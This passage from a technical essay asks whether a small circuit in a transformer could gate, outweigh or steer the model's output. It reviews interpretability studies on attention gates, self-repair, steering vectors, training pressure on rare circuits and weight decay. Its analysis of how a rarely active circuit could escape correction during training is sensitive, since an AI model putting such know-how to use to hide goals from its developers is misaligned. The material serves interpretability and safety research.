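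The signal is one term in the sum that each component reads. Franco and Crovella note that most earlier heads write something into the directions that a later head reads, and other writes can drown out a weak signal. This problem gets worse with distance. In Oskin's model, the change caused by a vector written before layer 3 had a cosine similarity of 0.70 with that vector three layers later and 0.25 nine layers later. By then, most of the change consisted of other components' reactions.

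Softmax also limits how far a gate can open. The following figures continue the example of the sink with four ordinary positions:

| Score of the sink | Weight on the two matches | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07% | |
| 7 | 1.3% | 20-fold |
| 4 | 21% | 16-fold |
| 1 | 76% | 3.7-fold |
| −2 | 87% | 1.15-fold |

The weight on the matches can never exceed 88 percent, because the two other positions always receive some of the weight. At the top of the table, the relative increase is very large, but the head still writes almost nothing. The same signal therefore affects heads with different starting sink scores very differently, so the assumption that all ninety outputs rise 3.7-fold is an idealisation.

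A circuit that works through gates can select only from responses that the rest of the network can already make. If a gate multiplies what ninety heads write by the same positive factor, their combined contribution keeps its sign, so amplifying heads that together favour "no" makes "no" more likely. A redirected head can copy only what some position in the prompt contains, a neuron can write only along its one vector, and a router can choose only among the experts that training has produced.

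A signal carried by a few directions can distinguish only a limited number of options. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small a list of objects, repeated all but one in a different order, and asked for the missing one. Scaling a single inhibition direction could shift the mover head's attention to the first or last object, but not to those in between. Three directions were enough to pick out each object in a short list, but at about nine or ten objects, the regions of this three-dimensional space for different objects began to break up.

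The signal made a large difference within that capacity. Merullo and colleagues raised accuracy on lists of three from 64 to 86 percent by setting the three directions by hand to the region for the right object. On lists of eight, accuracy reached about 51 percent, roughly what the unmodified model achieves on lists of four.

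## A measured case: a concentrated switch and a spread-out answer

The dilution argument and the argument against it are each partly right about how a language model learns a labelling rule from examples in its prompt. Gao and Gao traced this computation through Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. In Qwen3-4B, dozens of weak heads write the answer, much as the dilution argument would predict. But a signal along a single direction helps determine whether those heads copy anything from the prompt.

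### The task and the matched prompts

Each prompt lists up to twelve short texts, each followed by an arrow and a label, and ends with an unlabelled text and an arrow. In one set of prompts, strings of invented words ending in "-om" have the label "quil" and strings ending in "-ak" have the label "zorp". Other sets use ordinary sentences with labels such as "foo" and "bar". The labels are arbitrary, so the model can learn the rule only from the examples. A positive margin means the model favours the right label.

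Gao and Gao wrote the prompts in pairs that differ in one respect. In some pairs the two labels swap places, and in others the final text changes class. In a third kind, only two labels differ, so that one prompt uses two labels twice each and the other uses four labels once each. They patched components' outputs from one prompt of a pair into the other. As a control, they patched in outputs from prompts of the same class and length, which moved the margin by at most 0.06 nats.

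Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, shows why this control matters. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing five heads damaged the model's arithmetic with clock times, and restoring the leading head's output on the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage. Moving that head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21 nats. But moving it from another prompt that asked for the same computation raised it by 1.34, so the transferred output carried something more general than whether to add or subtract.

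In Qwen3-4B, heads in the middle layers add the class of each example's text to the label token that follows it, so the token holds both the label and the class. At the final arrow, heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, attend to labels whose class matches the final text and copy them. Patching the values of eight readers from a prompt with exchanged labels moved the margin by 2.16 nats towards the other label, while patching their keys moved it slightly the opposite way. When the example texts changed class instead, patching the keys produced the effect and patching the values did not.

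### An answer that no single head can write

Qwen3-4B has about ninety readers. Gao and Gao explain this number with a limit on what one head can write. Suppose that a head puts weight m on the labels it copies. Let Δv be the difference between the vectors it reads at the two labels, and let W be the matrix that turns what it reads into what it writes. Copying one label instead of the other changes the write by a vector of length at most m · |WΔv|. Its dot product with w is at most this length times |w|, and the final normalisation divides the result by ρ, which gives

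direct contribution ≤ m · |WΔv| · |w| / ρ

If no head can exceed β, and the heads' direct contributions make up the whole margin M, then at least M/β heads must contribute.

Gao and Gao found that the margin in Qwen3-4B swings by 1.3 nats when the final text changes class. No head directly wrote more than 0.2 nats of the answer, so one head can contribute at most 0.4 nats to the swing, by going from +0.2 to −0.2, and the full swing takes at least four heads. The margin itself averaged 0.68 nats, which also takes at least four. The model uses far more heads than this minimum. It takes 14 to carry half of the swing and 46 to carry 80 percent. In SmolLM3 the corresponding numbers are eight and 45.

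The bound takes the figure of 0.2 nats as given, without a reason for it to be so low. Nothing in the architecture prevents training from giving a head larger weights. Gao and Gao trained networks of 3.4 million parameters on a similar task, and one or two readers were enough for margins near 10 nats. Their direct test of the bound in Qwen3-4B was inconclusive. They predicted a drop of 0.3 to 0.5 nats from removing the seven heads with the largest direct contributions, but measured a drop of 0.16, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

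The head-removal experiments give clearer evidence that the answer is spread out. In Qwen3-4B, removing any one reader lowers the margin by at most 0.09 nats. Removing twenty together lowers it by 0.74, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers changes almost nothing. In Llama, 271 of the 288 heads that Gao and Gao tested each moved the margin by 0.03 nats or less, yet removing the twenty that ranked highest as readers lowered it by 0.56 nats on fresh prompts. An investigator testing one head at a time would have missed most of the mechanism.

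The readers write little of the answer directly. When the final text changes class, the direct contributions of attention in layers 21 to 29, where the readers are, account for 0.36 of the 1.33-nat swing. Patching the outputs of these attention layers and letting later components respond produces a swing of 1.10 nats. In a further test, about a quarter to a third of what twenty readers wrote reached the answer through attention heads in the last six layers, about 40 percent through the late MLPs, and the rest directly.

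Another group of 24 heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, opposes the readers by writing against the label that the model has just seen. Removing them nearly triples the margin, raising it by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads. The brakes seem to correct a bias in the readers, whose attention scores are 0.5 to 0.85 nats higher for the last example than for the first. Without the brakes, the model favours whichever label came last. The brakes would therefore oppose a component that pushed the answer towards a recent label.

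### Why a few stronger heads are not enough

Strengthening a few readers does not seem to make the others unnecessary, so the weakness of each reader is probably not the only reason there are so many. Gao and Gao doubled the output of three readers, which raised the margin by 0.40 nats with labels such as "zorp" and by 0.25 with labels such as "foo". Doubling three random heads added at most 0.04. But multiplying the output of the three readers by eight lowered the margin by 0.56 and 0.84 nats, respectively.

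Removing the other seventeen of the twenty leading readers lowered the margin by 0.89 and 0.50 nats. Multiplying the remaining three by four still left the margin 0.46 and 0.44 nats below normal, and multiplying them by eight made it worse. So the seventeen must carry information that the three lack. Gao and Gao leave open why training spread the computation this way.

A single large write also did badly at an earlier stage. For some rules, SmolLM3 fails to attach the class to the label tokens. Gao and Gao added the missing class direction by hand, either all at one layer or divided equally among four:

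| Total amount added | At one layer | Over four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Natural size | +0.37 nats | +0.56 nats |
| Twice that size | +0.20 nats | +0.69 nats |

They suggest that each layer reads and reshapes what the previous one wrote, which a single large write bypasses.

In the Qwen3 family, bigger models depend less on their strongest reader. Removing that reader reduced the margin by 22 percent at 0.6 billion parameters, 18 percent at 1.7 and 4 billion, and 15 percent at 8 billion. The combined effect of all readers rose from 2.1 to 5.9 nats. The dilution argument predicts this trend, but four models from one family are weak evidence about models a hundred times larger.

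The balance between groups of heads also changes with model size. When the labels are meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food", swapping them makes the examples conflict with the words' meanings. The two influences roughly cancel in the smallest model, with a margin of −0.03 nats, while the largest model favors the examples by 1.05 nats. Over the same range, the combined strength of the heads that suppress the words' meanings grows from 1.7 to 4.0 nats. The smallest model already has every kind of component, so the outcome depends on which group is stronger.

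Keeping only part of the network gives a rough idea of the whole circuit's size. Gao and Gao kept the late MLPs and 79 heads at the final arrow, and replaced what every other head wrote there with its output on another prompt. About 60 percent of the margin survived. When they kept 189 heads, the margin was higher than in the intact model, because some of the replaced heads were brakes. A random set of the same size did far worse. The part of the network that suffices to write this answer therefore contains about a sixth of the model's heads, even counting only one position.

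### Two heads that identify the class

Identifying the class of the final text, which must happen before the readers can find matching labels, is much more concentrated. In Qwen3-4B, two heads in neighbouring layers do much of this. Patching their outputs from a prompt whose final text belongs to the other class moved the margin by 0.53 nats, or 40 percent of the full swing. Random pairs of heads from the same layers each moved it by less than 0.05 nats.

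These two heads work almost entirely through other heads. When Gao and Gao held the attention queries of layers 24 to 35 at their original values, 93 percent of the effect disappeared. About 64 percent of what the pair writes, measured by squared length, lies in the directions that the readers use to match classes, compared with 4 percent for the same number of random directions. The pair therefore determines which labels the readers copy, and the readers and later components produce the answer.

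This is good evidence for premise 2, but it does not show that the pair of heads controls the answer. The average margin was 0.68 nats, so a change of 0.53 would still leave the original label ahead by about 0.15 nats. The pair could reverse close decisions, but not the typical one. SmolLM3 and Llama have no comparable pair, because they spread this step over more heads.

A few heads can have a large effect when they only have to specify the rule, as a different task shows. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct five examples in which the same number k had been added to various inputs. They averaged the outputs of 33 heads for each k and added these averages to the residual stream in prompts without examples. When only three heads' outputs depended on k, and the other thirty contributed the same average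 for every k, the model answered 79 percent of the prompts correctly, compared with 87 percent when it was given the real examples.

One head alone gave only 21 percent, but multiplying its output by six raised this to 85 percent. Amplification probably works here because the head already contains enough information about k and later layers do the addition, whereas Gao and Gao's three readers lacked something that the other seventeen had. Hu and colleagues also tested the three heads in ordinary use, on prompts with examples, and accuracy fell from 87 to 43 percent when they replaced the heads' outputs with averages.

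Heads that specify a task seem to matter more generally. Yin and Steinhardt (*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, 2025) found that in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters, accuracy on tasks learned from examples depends mainly on such heads. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads, as long as the top 2 percent of task-specifying heads were kept. A small circuit may therefore have more influence by specifying what later components should do than by writing the answer itself.

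### A signal that switches the readers on

Most text contains no labelled examples, so a model that copied a label after every arrow would usually be wrong. Qwen3-4B mostly does not copy labels until one has repeated in the prompt. It gives the right label about 20 percent of the time with one example per class, 60 to 80 percent with two, and 96 percent with six. It can give the right label even if that label occurs only once, as long as others in the prompt repeat.

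Gao and Gao found a direction in the stream at the final arrow that separates prompts with repeated labels from their matched twins. In layer 23, prompts with a repetition project to about +18 on this direction, and those without project to about −21. The signal lowers the score of the attention sink relative to the matching labels by 1.75, 3.25 and 3.65 nats in the three readers they report in detail. The ratio of attention on a matching label to attention on the sink therefore rises 6-fold to 38-fold. In a broader group of readers, the average drop was 0.74 nats, which only doubles the ratio. Random directions of the same length moved the score by at most about 0.2 nats.

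The signal reaches many heads but is not well aligned with any of them. Across 89 heads that read it, its average cosine with the direction that controls attention to the sink is −0.03, about twice the magnitude expected for a random direction. In the clearest cases, the cosine is about −0.1. Slight alignment can add up across many heads, as it can with writes to the output.

To test the effect on the answer, Gao and Gao fitted the direction separately in four Qwen3 models. They added the signal at its natural size to prompts without a repeated label, and removed the same amount from prompts with one. The table gives the resulting change in the margin, in nats:

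| Model | Signal added | Twice the signal added | Random direction added | Signal removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +1.75 | +1.96 | −0.13 | −1.35 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.95 | +1.71 | +0.02 | −0.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.25 | +0.78 | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.11 | +1.10 | +0.09 | −1.07 |

The effect has no steady trend with model size, whereas individual readers' share of the margin shrank as the models grew. In Qwen3-4B, the confidence interval for the increase of 0.25 includes zero, although the double dose and the removal had clear effects.

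The signal fits the part of premise 2 about gates, because it changes how much the readers copy without specifying "foo" or "bar". It favours the right label only because the readers, once released, attend mostly to matching examples. A circuit that controlled this signal could determine whether the model uses its examples, but it would need something like the two class-identifying heads to determine which label the model gives.

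It is also less clear that a small circuit produces the signal. Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 detect repeated labels, and later heads average these outputs over the label positions and pass the result to the final arrow. Removing the sixteen heads lowered the projection from +18.3 to −0.3, about halfway to its value without repetition. Gao and Gao do not know where the other half comes from. Even the half they traced to these heads is uncertain, because removing the same heads in a later experiment lowered the signal only to +13.

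The signal's route to the answer is also only partly known. Gao and Gao removed the sixteen heads, added the signal by hand, and then deleted it from the queries of twenty readers while leaving it everywhere else. This reduced its effect on the answer by a quarter to a third in the main experiment, and by about half in another run. Deleting it from the queries of all heads in layers 23 to 35 reduced the effect no further. The rest of the effect may come through heads that each respond weakly, or through the same twenty readers in a way the deletion did not block.

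Removing the repetition detectors closes the gate, as measured by the model's behaviour, only in Qwen3-4B. There it lowered the margin by 0.28 nats on prompts with repeated labels, and adding the signal back restored the margin to within 0.04 nats of normal. In SmolLM3, removing the detectors raised the margin by 0.90 nats. In Llama it lowered the margin by 0.39 nats, but Gao and Gao do not count this as evidence for the gate, because the same heads carry other information. Llama's gate is also weaker. The model still gives a label on 67 percent of prompts without repetition, compared with 10 percent for Qwen3-4B.

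Some independent evidence supports switches of this kind. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) reports a single direction that helps models choose between information in the prompt and what they learned in training. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025) tried using this direction on tasks where models rely too much on their prior expectations, but it had little effect, and changing its strength only reduced accuracy. So a direction that controls one kind of choice may not control a seemingly similar one.

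The same caution applies to calling a head a reader or a brake. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 on a wide range of text and found that their behaviour rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. Gao and Gao's labels describe what the heads do in these prompts, and they may do other things on other text.

### When training builds a switch

Premise 4 requires training to produce a controlling circuit, or at least to leave it in place. Softmax attention almost automatically provides part of what the gate requires. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) analyzes a model that must write the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger appears, and zero everywhere else. A single attention layer that does this with sufficiently small error must put almost all its attention on the first token when there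 is no trigger.

If the layer put substantial weight on ordinary tokens instead, it could write zero only if their value vectors were nearly zero, and then it could not output their average when the trigger appeared. In a model with several layers, at least one layer must use the sink at some position. Ran-Milo also proves that a form of attention whose weights need not sum to one can do the task without a sink. A gate can act on the sink, but training still has to build the signal that controls the gate.

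To find out when it does, Gao and Gao trained four-layer networks from scratch on a synthetic version of the labelling task. Each text contained three words that shared one class, and the labels changed from prompt to prompt. In one version, every prompt contained repeated labels. In another, half the prompts had no repetition, but copying the matching label was still correct. All six networks learned to copy labels, but none developed a working gate. They did equally well with and without repetition, and a direction fitted to separate the two kinds of prompt performed close to chance.

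In a third version, whenever no label repeated, the correct answer was a random label that did not appear in the examples, so copying was always wrong on those prompts. Four of five networks learned the task, and all four developed a gate. Their margins, which compare the label that copying would give with the other labels in the prompt, were about 9 nats with repetition and about 2 without it.

Steering along the fitted direction could both open and close the gate in only one of the four networks, where it raised the margin from 2.3 to 8.0 nats one way and lowered it from 9.0 to 1.1 the other. Two networks responded strongly only one way, and the fourth responded barely more than it did to a random vector. The fitted direction therefore captures only part of the mechanism in most of these networks.

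These results support premise 4 for circuits that improve predictions. The same architecture developed a gate only when copying indiscriminately was harmful. Gao and Gao infer that pretrained models have a gate for a similar reason, since labels that never repeat are weak evidence of a consistent rule. Checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model family, are consistent with this. From the first checkpoint, the 1-billion-parameter model could copy repeated labels, but it did not begin to withhold labels that had not repeated until it had trained on between 315 and 839 billion tokens.

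An optimizing component could arise in the same way if it helped prediction, but the experiment gives no reason to expect one that doesn't help. The experiment also made the gate useful in half of all training prompts. Training would do far less to form a switch that mattered in only one prompt in ten thousand, though it would also do little to remove that switch if it had formed for some other reason.

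## How the rest of the network pushes back

A circuit could write strongly along a decision direction and still fail to control the output. Later components may cancel its effect within a single run, which would make premise 3 false, or training may weaken it over many steps, which would make premise 4 false. The main reason to expect cancellation is self-repair, in which later parts of a network make up for a component that researchers have removed.

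### Self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. On each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how every later layer's direct contribution to the top answer changed.

In the examples studied, when a layer was removed, a later attention layer contributed more. Many late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that such backup comes from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network. This model was trained without dropout, so there must be another cause.

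Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from a range of models running on ordinary text. They defined the repair as

self-repair = (change in the correct token's logit) − (change in the head's direct contribution)

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing a helpful head raised the logit.

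Some of the repair comes from the final normalisation. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the removal, and no later component responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct contribution)

A head's output tends to point in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it usually makes the stream shorter and the divisor smaller. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the original divisor S is 2 percent larger than the new divisor S′. The smaller divisor adds 0.30 to the logit and the missing contribution subtracts 0.51, for a net change of −0.21. Normalisation alone therefore makes up for more than half the loss.

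Rushing and Nanda estimated that, on the tokens where each head mattered most, normalisation restored around 30 percent of the head's direct contribution, averaged over many layers. They had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to get a usable average, and they consider the figure rough. Normalisation doesn't change the sign of the margin, so it can restore the model's confidence in an answer but can't bring back an answer the model no longer prefers.

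A few neurons made up for much of the remaining loss. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron in the last MLP made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct contribution in over 40 percent of cases. Such neurons had often pushed the output in the opposite direction to the head while it was present, and pushed less after it was removed.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) found evidence that repair weakens as models grow. They removed heads that copy the right name from six Pythia models and compared the models on the two-name task at the point where the direct loss was 0.5 nats. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, made up for all of this loss. In the largest, with 12 billion, the margin still fell by 0.38 nats.

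This is partly because the smaller model has more opposition that can be released. Some of its heads write against the name the model is about to output, much like the brakes in Qwen3-4B. These heads reduce the margin by about 1.1 nats in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest.

The largest model still responds to damage. In a second experiment, removing 0.85 nats of direct contribution lowered its margin by 0.58 nats. When Gupta and colleagues held the main backup heads at their normal outputs, the margin fell by 0.88 nats. Yet the changes in all the remaining attention heads, apart from the suppressing ones, added up to only 0.07 nats, perhaps because many cancelled each other.

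*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. Removing the five strongest induction heads reduced GPT-2 Large's gain from repetition in random text by only 3.6 percent, compared with 63.7 percent in the most affected model. But five heads are a smaller part of the mechanism in a larger model. In Pythia-2.8B, a group of 443 heads accounted for 97.1 percent of the gain. A small loss may therefore mean that many other heads already contributed to the gain before the removal. Gupta and colleagues' comparison is better suited to measuring repair because it matches the size of the damage, although it covers only one task.

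### From a missing write to an extra one

Whether self-repair makes a network resist an unusually strong write depends on how the repair works. Suppose a component contributes x to the output, but removing it lowers the output by only 0.3x. If a backup starts only when the usual write is missing, doubling the write adds the full x. If a later component always cancels 70% of the write, doubling it adds only 0.3x, and a circuit must write about 3.3 times as much to get the same effect.

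Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is mostly opposition that was already present before the ablation. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the margin in favour of the correct answer.

Instead of deleting these core neurons, they varied their activations along a scale λ. A value of 1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each later unit r contributed to the verdict, and fitted a line:

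E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

The constant own_r is the part that doesn't depend on the core neurons. If the slope γ_r is negative, the unit is a counterweight, meaning it supports the verdict more as the core neurons support it less. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the responses at values in between, whereas a backup that switches on only after a loss would have produced a bend.

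Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose writes promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so counterweights may be less common across the whole network. The response also levels off when λ goes far beyond −1, so a counterweight can cancel only a limited amount.

The same experiment includes cases where a few neurons push much harder than usual. The table gives the margin in nats in favour of the right verdicts, summed over a true statement and its false counterpart. "Full swap" means λ = −1, and the later columns show the results of moving the core neurons two, three and four times as far.

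| Model | Neurons moved | Normal | Full swap | Twice as far | Three times | Four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 7.8 | 3.7 | −1.4 | −6.8 | −12.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9.5 | 4.4 | −2.3 | −5.6 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 18.8 | 8.5 | −4.7 | −15.8 | −23.4 |

A full swap left the correct verdict ahead, but moving the neurons twice as far reversed it in all three models. In Llama, a single neuron was enough, and each further step moved the margin by more than 5 nats, with no sign of growing resistance. In Gemma, the last step moved it by only 1.5 nats. Counterweights opposed the change. When Gemma's core neurons had moved twice the distance of a full swap, the margin on true statements was −0.83 nats, and overriding one counterweight took it to −1.90.

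This strongly supports premise 3 for very large writes. But the larger steps take the neurons outside their natural range, so the experiment shows how much the network can resist but not what these neurons do in ordinary use.

Feedback can also amplify what a component writes to the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda added an attention head's output to the stream that the same head reads. Some heads then contributed less, in proportion to the amount added, while others contributed more.

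### Vectors added from outside

There is a mathematical limit to how much later layers can cancel. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves that their total response to an added vector stays bounded, because each layer reads a normalised copy of the stream. Let h be the stream where the experimenter adds α times a vector v, and let R be the sum of everything that later layers write. The final state is h + αv + R, and the length of R never exceeds some constant C. Therefore

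w · (final state) ≥ w · h + α (w · v) − |w| · C

If v has any positive projection onto w, a large enough α determines the choice. The inequality doesn't establish whether the necessary α is realistic, and a component's own weights limit how much it can write.

Later layers remove part of a vector added at ordinary strength. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added vectors for concepts such as "dust" and "betrayal" to Llama 3.1 8B. The projection of the disturbance onto the added vector fell roughly exponentially over the following layers. The residual stream also became more similar to its normal state, partly because the stream grows with depth.

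At the strongest setting in the first layer, the vectors still moved the margin by about 3.2 nats towards "yes", whether the question was about detecting the vector or about humans breathing underwater. The model usually preferred "no" on the detection question by about 4 nats, so the shift was not quite enough to change its answer. When Hahami and colleagues added a vector to one of ten sentences at layer 2, the model could identify the sentence with up to 88 percent accuracy. Attention heads had carried information about the disturbance to the final position before the disturbance faded. The amount of a vector that remains along its original direction is therefore a poor measure of its remaining influence.

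Other measurements suggest that disturbances change form more than they disappear. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) follows the effects of vectors that improve a model's reasoning. The direction of each effect drifted through later layers, but its cosine with the earlier direction stayed above 0.3. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares changes to the stream's direction with equally large changes to its length. By the final layer, the changes in direction had grown 24.8-fold and the changes in length 7.8-fold. The undisturbed stream also grows with depth, so both kinds of change grew by less than this relative to the stream.

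*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes regions of the residual stream where changes hardly affect the output. The boundaries of these regions became sharper as training progressed and were sharper in larger models. A weak write may therefore have almost no effect until it pushes the stream across a boundary.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether the distance to the boundary depends on direction. They rotated the stream in an early layer towards meaningful directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she" sentences, and towards mixtures of two such directions. Let a and b be the amounts along the two directions, each as a fraction of the amount that is enough on its own. The boundary then followed the curve

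aᵖ + bᵖ = 1

If p is 2, an even mixture has to be just as long as a pure direction to cross the boundary. For the meaningful directions in Gemma-2-9B the median p was 2.3, while random directions gave about 2. At 2.3, an even mixture has to be

2^(1/2 − 1/2.3) ≈ 1.05

times as long. So a circuit that writes along a direction the network already uses has an advantage over one that writes a mixture, but only a small one. The advantage may be larger for the network's true features, since the tested directions are probably imperfect estimates of them.

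Resistance can also appear in the text a model writes. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that explicitly restart an answer while a steering vector is still active. Removing internal features associated with self-correction reduced these restarts by 25 percent. A circuit that controls the output at one token may therefore lose its influence a few sentences later.

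### What training corrects

Unlike a vector that an experimenter adds, a circuit that forms during training is active while training adjusts the components after it, so those components can adapt to it. Gupta and colleagues found signs of such adaptation in four Pythia models at different stages of training. In some of these models, middle layers favoured the right name more strongly than the final output did. Over training, the strength of the suppressing heads broadly followed the size of this excess. This fits the idea that training builds suppression to correct an excess, though Gupta and colleagues did not intervene in training to test it.

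If the idea is right, the network will develop counterweights to a circuit that often pushes too hard, but few to one that rarely acts. A rarely active circuit could still trigger existing counterweights if it writes along a direction that they read.

Rarity also weakens the pressure to remove the circuit itself. If a circuit is active on a fraction p of training inputs and raises the loss there by an average of c, it raises the overall average by

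p · c

Suppose one circuit adds 0.05 nats of loss on a fifth of all tokens, which raises the average loss by 0.01 nats. Another adds 5 nats on one token in 10,000, which raises the average by 0.0005 nats. The second circuit adds 100 times as much loss when it is active but only a twentieth as much to the average.

At one token in 10,000, the second circuit would still cause a billion bad predictions over 10 trillion training tokens, or 400 in every batch of 4 million. Each correction would be small compared with everything else in the batch, but the corrections would add up if they consistently pointed the same way. A circuit active on one token in a trillion would cause only ten bad predictions in all of training, and would probably escape correction.

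The optimizer also affects the size of the updates. Adam, a common choice, divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size. Weights that affect only rare inputs have small average gradients, so this division can make their updates much larger than we would expect from p · c.

A harmful circuit can also survive because it is useful elsewhere. If the second circuit lowers the loss by 0.001 nats on half of all tokens, the gain balances the harm. Training would then remove the harm only if it separated the two functions.

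A circuit can dominate the output without raising the loss if it gives good answers. The agent that learned to seek red things found every door in training, so weakening whatever made it seek red would not have lowered the loss. Training therefore puts little direct pressure on a circuit that controls the output but gives the same answers as the heuristics on the training data.

### What weight decay favours

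Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This is roughly equivalent to penalising the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay can favour either many weak units or a few strong ones, depending on how many weights each unit multiplies together.

Suppose that n equal units must produce a total effect k, so that each produces k/n. If a unit's effect is the product of m penalised weights, the penalty is smallest when those weights are equal, and each is then (k/n)^(1/m). Adding up the squares of all n · m weights gives

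cost = n · m · (k/n)^(2/m) = m · k^(2/m) · n^(1 − 2/m)

For a total effect of 8, the costs are:

| Weights multiplied in each unit | Formula | 1 unit | 8 units | 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k²/n | 64 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 2k | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 · k^(2/3) · n^(1/3) | 12 | 24 | 48 |

When each unit has one trainable weight, as when training adjusts only the output weights of fixed detectors, spreading an effect across many units takes a much smaller sum of squared weights than concentrating it in a few. But an ordinary neuron in its active range multiplies an input weight by an output weight, so the smallest possible sum is the same however many neurons share the effect. The same holds for the value and output matrices of an attention head if its attention weights stay fixed.

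When a gated neuron's gate reading is well above zero, the gate is nearly linear and the neuron's effect is close to a product of three weights, one for each of its two readings and one for its output. One strong neuron then incurs a smaller weight-decay penalty than many weak ones with the same total effect, so weight decay may favour concentration in gated MLPs, which make up a large part of most recent models.

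This is a heuristic, because it assumes that the units are interchangeable and that training finds the arrangement that minimises the loss plus a simple penalty on the weights. Training with Adam may not find that arrangement, because Adam rescales the gradients and its usual form of weight decay shrinks the weights separately. Normalisation can also let some weights shrink without changing the output.

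Noise favours spreading an effect over many units, because if each of n units has an independent error proportional to the size of its effect, the relative error of the total falls as 1/√n. Dropout has a similar effect. If it switches off each unit with a probability of 10 percent and scales up the rest to compensate, the standard deviation of the total is 33 percent of k with one unit and about 4 percent with 64.

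Weight decay can also remove a circuit that never affects the training loss. Suppose the learning rate averages 0.0002 and the decay coefficient is 0.1. Each step then multiplies a weight by 1 − 0.00002, and after 100,000 steps a weight that receives no other updates has shrunk to

(1 − 0.00002)^100,000 ≈ 0.14

of its original size. A gated neuron in its near-linear range would keep only 0.14³, or about 0.3 percent, of its effect. A circuit that doesn't improve predictions is therefore unlikely to last through a long training run unless it shares most of its weights with something that does, or forms close to the end.

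## From changing an output to steering behaviour: what an optimizing component would need

A circuit that survives training and outweighs the rest of the sum may still be only a crude switch. Premise 5 adds that the circuit searches over options and compares them against an objective. To test this premise, we have to distinguish three ways a small part can change what a network does. It can disturb the network, making the output worse without moving it towards any particular result. It can switch the network from one existing behaviour to another. Or it can steer, producing different outputs in different situations so that they all lead to the same outcome.

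Suppose ten forks lie between an agent and a door, and at each fork the correct turn is equally likely to be left or right. A component that makes the agent turn left every time controls all ten outputs, but the agent reaches the door in one maze in 1,024. To steer the agent to the door, the component has to favour left at some forks and right at others, depending on where the door is.

### Deleting one number

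Deleting one of Llama-7B's roughly seven billion parameters makes the model write gibberish. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this parameter a super weight. It is one coordinate of the vector that a neuron in the third layer writes, and it produces most of the model's massive activation.

| Weights deleted | Mean accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
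|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| The super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| The 7,000 other largest weights | 69.2% | 6.1 |

The intact model completes "Summer is hot. Winter is" with "cold", at 81 percent probability. Without the super weight, its most likely next word is "the", at 9 percent. Restoring the massive activation by hand recovered only about 42 percent of the lost accuracy, so the weight also affects accuracy in some other way.

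The super weight, like the massive activation it produces, matters a great deal to the model but offers almost no control over the outcome. When Yu and colleagues multiplied it by factors between 0 and 3, accuracy improved only very slightly at best. That particular weight is also not essential. *Superweight Surgery* describes an OLMo-1B model that recovered about 93 percent of the performance it had lost without the weight, after training of a small patch to one row of a matrix. The training produced a different, more distributed solution rather than restoring the missing weight.

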